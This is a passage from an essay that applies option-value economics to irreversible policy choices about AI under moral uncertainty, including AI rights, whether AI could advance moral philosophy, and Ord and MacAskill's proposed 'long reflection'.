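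Some of these people work for AI companies and have an interest in making AI sound powerful. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most people had expected too little progress. Only company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. If Hassabis's forecast is off by the same proportion, AGI will arrive in two to nine years. This applies a finding about short forecasts to a much longer one, but even nine years is only about a third of the time Parliament had before scientists reached the 14-day limit. Erdil's forecast of 2040 is 14 years away.

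Given these forecasts, people who make rules for AI cannot count on having 25 years to find out what is wrong with those rules. The forecast dates are not deadlines for resolving the philosophical questions, though. A powerful AI system could exist for years before anyone used it to do something irreversible, and it might help legislators revise their rules faster.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

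In 1974 two economics papers explained why irreversible choices deserve extra caution. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a government that could either develop a natural area or preserve it. Once the government builds on the land it can't bring back the wilderness, but if it waits it can still build later. They showed that the government should count the loss of that choice against building, even if it doesn't mind taking risks. Claude Henry showed independently that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose irreversible projects too often. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value."

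The same reasoning applies to moral uncertainty. Suppose a government is considering whether to give certain AI systems strong legal rights, including a right not to be shut down. On one moral view these systems have moral status, and the policy is worth +100. On another view they don't, and people would be giving up money and control for nothing, which is worth −100. The government thinks the first view has a probability of 0.6 and the second a probability of 0.4. It can act now or wait for a while, and three other numbers matter:

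- **c** is the cost of waiting.
- **q** is the probability that people will learn during that time which view is right.
- **k** is the cost of undoing the policy if they learn that it was a mistake. It includes any harm done before they undo it. If k = 100, undoing the policy is no better than leaving it in place, so in effect nobody can undo it.

If the government acts now and the first view is right, it gets 100. If the second view is right, it finds out with probability q and undoes the policy, which leaves it with −k. Otherwise the policy stays, and the result is −100. The expected value of acting now is

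0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × [qk + (1 − q) × 100] = 20 + 40q − 0.4kq.

If the government waits, it learns the truth with probability q and then adopts the policy only if the first view is right, which is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 on average. If it learns nothing, it is back where it started, and adopts the policy because the average result is still 60 − 40 = 20. The expected value of waiting is

60q + 20(1 − q) − c = 20 + 40q − c.

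The first two terms are the same in both results, so acting now is better when

**c > 0.4kq.**

The right-hand side is the chance that the policy is wrong and people find out, multiplied by the cost of undoing it. Waiting saves that much, so waiting is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. The table gives the highest cost at which waiting is still worthwhile.

| | Nothing learned (q = 0) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
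|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo (k = 10) | 0 | 0.4 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Hard to undo (k = 50) | 0 | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| Impossible to undo (k = 100) | 0 | 4 | 20 | 36 |

When people have a 50% chance of learning the truth, the government should accept ten times as much loss to delay a policy it can never undo as to delay one it can undo with little loss. So it might reasonably grant a few AI systems limited rights for five years, but hesitate to put the same rights in a constitution that those systems could help defend.

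The first column is more surprising. If nobody will learn anything during a delay, the delay is never worth any loss, even for a policy that nobody can undo, because the government would later face the same choice with the same information.

The example assumes that people learn as much by waiting as by acting, which is often false. Doctors learned how long a body could survive after a diagnosis of brain death partly because some families kept relatives on ventilators. A government that tries a policy on a small scale may learn more than one that waits, which is a reason for cautious trials. Such trials don't help with decisions that can't be made on a small scale.

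### What follows if nothing will be learned

A skeptic can use the first column to argue against waiting. Philosophers have argued about ethics for more than two thousand years without agreeing. If they won't agree in the next ten years either, a ten-year delay to let them think is a waste. If the chance of an answer in that time is 1 percent, the government in the example should accept a loss of no more than 0.4 from waiting, even if the policy is permanent.

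This is a good argument against waiting for an answer, but not for going ahead. The government in the example acts because it thinks the policy is more likely to be right than wrong. If the probabilities were reversed and nobody could learn more, the policy would have an expected value of −20, and the government should reject it permanently. Larger stakes can have the same effect. If the government kept its original probabilities but being wrong would cost 1,000 instead of 100, the expected value would be −340. People who think an irreversible decision about AI could be catastrophic may therefore have a strong reason to reject it, even if they don't expect philosophers to find an answer.

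"Unanswerable" is also too strong a word for many of these questions. People came to agree that slavery was wrong, and some disputes that look purely philosophical rest partly on facts. Shewmon showed that one of the main reasons for equating death with brain death was false, although he didn't discover what death is. Waiting can be useful even without a complete answer, as long as the government learns something that might change its decision.

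### Whether AI could speed up philosophy

AI might raise the chance of learning. Someone who expects superintelligent systems to answer in a year what philosophers couldn't answer in two thousand has a good reason to put off irreversible decisions until after that year. The writer known as Bentham’s Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research group Forethought, puts the odds at about 60 percent that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. The post offers three reasons for hope:

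- Philosophers mostly don't need experiments, so AI systems could work on their problems as fast as they can think.
- People already know many things that they can't check, such as that the universe wasn't created five minutes ago with false signs of age. Evolution didn't select people for philosophical skill, so systems that engineers deliberately train for it might do better.
- Once there are superintelligent systems, they can help to design better ways of doing philosophy.

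The second reason is weaker for ethics than for the age of the universe, because nearly everyone agrees that the universe is old, while thoughtful people disagree about the moral questions that matter for policy. Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' philosophical answers below those of doctoral students and above those of most undergraduates.

The post describes two ways to make AI systems better. In the first, human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether the graders like their conclusions. Engineers use the grades to train a better system, which grades the next one, and so on. This relies on people often being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. But as Bentham's Bulldog admits, the ideal Kantian might reason exactly as well as the ideal utilitarian, in which case the grades would keep improving while the two still disagreed. A bias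 in the first graders could also pass to every later system.

The second method, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to build several superintelligent systems that form beliefs in different ways. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, and another might give more weight to simple theories. Engineers would test them on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as physics or forecasting, and then ask the best performers the philosophical questions.

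Shulman's method is ingenious, and it would be better than trusting whichever system sounded wisest. But a preference for simple theories might help a system predict the weather and still mislead it about ethics. A system could also reason perfectly from bad starting points. For example, if it began with no concern for animals, it could reason without error and never acquire any. Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting answers on which different systems agree, but their agreement is less convincing because they all learned from much the same human writing.

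The 60 percent estimate also cannot serve as q in the example, because it does not cover when such AI systems might exist. Suppose they are possible with probability 0.6 and, if they are possible, there is a one in four chance that someone builds them during a ten-year delay. Then q is at most 0.15, and a government facing a permanent choice should accept a loss of up to 6 from waiting.

### Why progress in mathematics is weak evidence

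AI systems have recently solved famous open problems in mathematics, and someone might expect them to solve philosophical problems next. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language, which lets a computer program check that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Engineers can therefore let an AI system attempt millions of proofs and reward it whenever the program accepts one, without a human reading any of them.

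A computer could also check the argument that nuclear deterrence is wrong because it requires an intention to do wrong. Once the argument was tidied a little, a proof checker would confirm almost instantly that the conclusion follows from the premises. This would not resolve the disagreement among Kavka, Quinlan and the American bishops, which was about the premises, because a proof checker takes premises as given.

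Formal methods do help philosophers, for example by showing that several attractive principles contradict one another, as economists have done for methods of combining votes. People then know that they have to give up at least one of the principles, but not which one.

Timothy Williamson, of the University of Oxford, regards philosophy as a science that differs from physics no more than some other sciences do. If he is right, AI systems that become good at other sciences may well become good at philosophy too. Dai objects that people have precise accounts of how mathematics and natural science work, but nothing comparable for philosophy. His interview with Forethought discusses whether the wisdom of the most advanced AI systems must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

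Dai is right about training, at least, because engineers can improve a system much more easily when they can tell with little effort whether it has succeeded. AI systems may still become good philosophers, since some of the skills they learn in mathematics, such as noticing a hidden assumption, are also useful in philosophy. But people will find it harder to know if they do. Someone who can't follow a proof can trust a proof checker, but has nothing similar to trust when they can't follow an AI system's argument about the moral status of insects.

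### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a much longer wait. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity should first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level and keep it there. People would then begin a "long reflection," thinking carefully about what kind of future would be best before doing anything that commits them to one. MacAskill discusses the same idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

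In the terms of the example, a long reflection makes q as high as possible by making the wait very long. Ord and MacAskill weigh that delay against everything that could come afterwards. If humanity could survive for a billion years, a thousand years of reflection would take up one millionth of that time. In Ord's version, most people would get on with their lives during the reflection, and humanity would put off only irreversible choices.

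Governments would have to agree to hold back, and then stop anyone who didn't. They are far from doing so. In September 2026 President Donald Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information about the dangers of AI, but Condon also quotes him as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes." The economist Robin Hanson objects that only a powerful world government could enforce a long reflection, and that it might never give up its power. MacAskill acknowledges a version of this problem, which is that people might first have to lock in some institutions to stop anyone from locking in their values.

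Delay also harms people. About 60 million people die every year, and advanced AI might help to save many of them. Defenders of a long reflection can reply that it needn't hold up medical research, because a new drug doesn't commit humanity to anything forever. Similarly, a government needn't wait for the reflection to end before banning cages for hens, because it could later lift the ban. But the benefits can't always be separated from the irreversible step. If only a superintelligent system could cure a disease, and building one risked a permanent loss of control, then people with the disease would die because of the delay.

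Postponing a decision can harm people who never agreed to the delay. The US Constitution put off any federal ban on importing enslaved people for 20 years. Some delegates could tell themselves that they were leaving the matter open, but traders used the time to bring in tens of thousands more people.

Even the wish to keep options open is a value judgment that people can reasonably reject. Someone who thinks preventing extreme suffering matters most may want humanity to give up the option of creating trillions of digital minds, because some of them would suffer. She would see preserving that option as a serious risk rather than a neutral pause. Somebody also has to decide who takes part in the reflection and how it ends, and different rules could lead to different conclusions.

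Ord and MacAskill can answer that people with very different values all have reason to avoid being wrong forever. That should appeal to anyone who thinks they might be wrong. But someone who is certain that God has already revealed how people should live, or that AI systems are suffering now, has much less to gain from another century of discussion and may think every year of it makes things worse.
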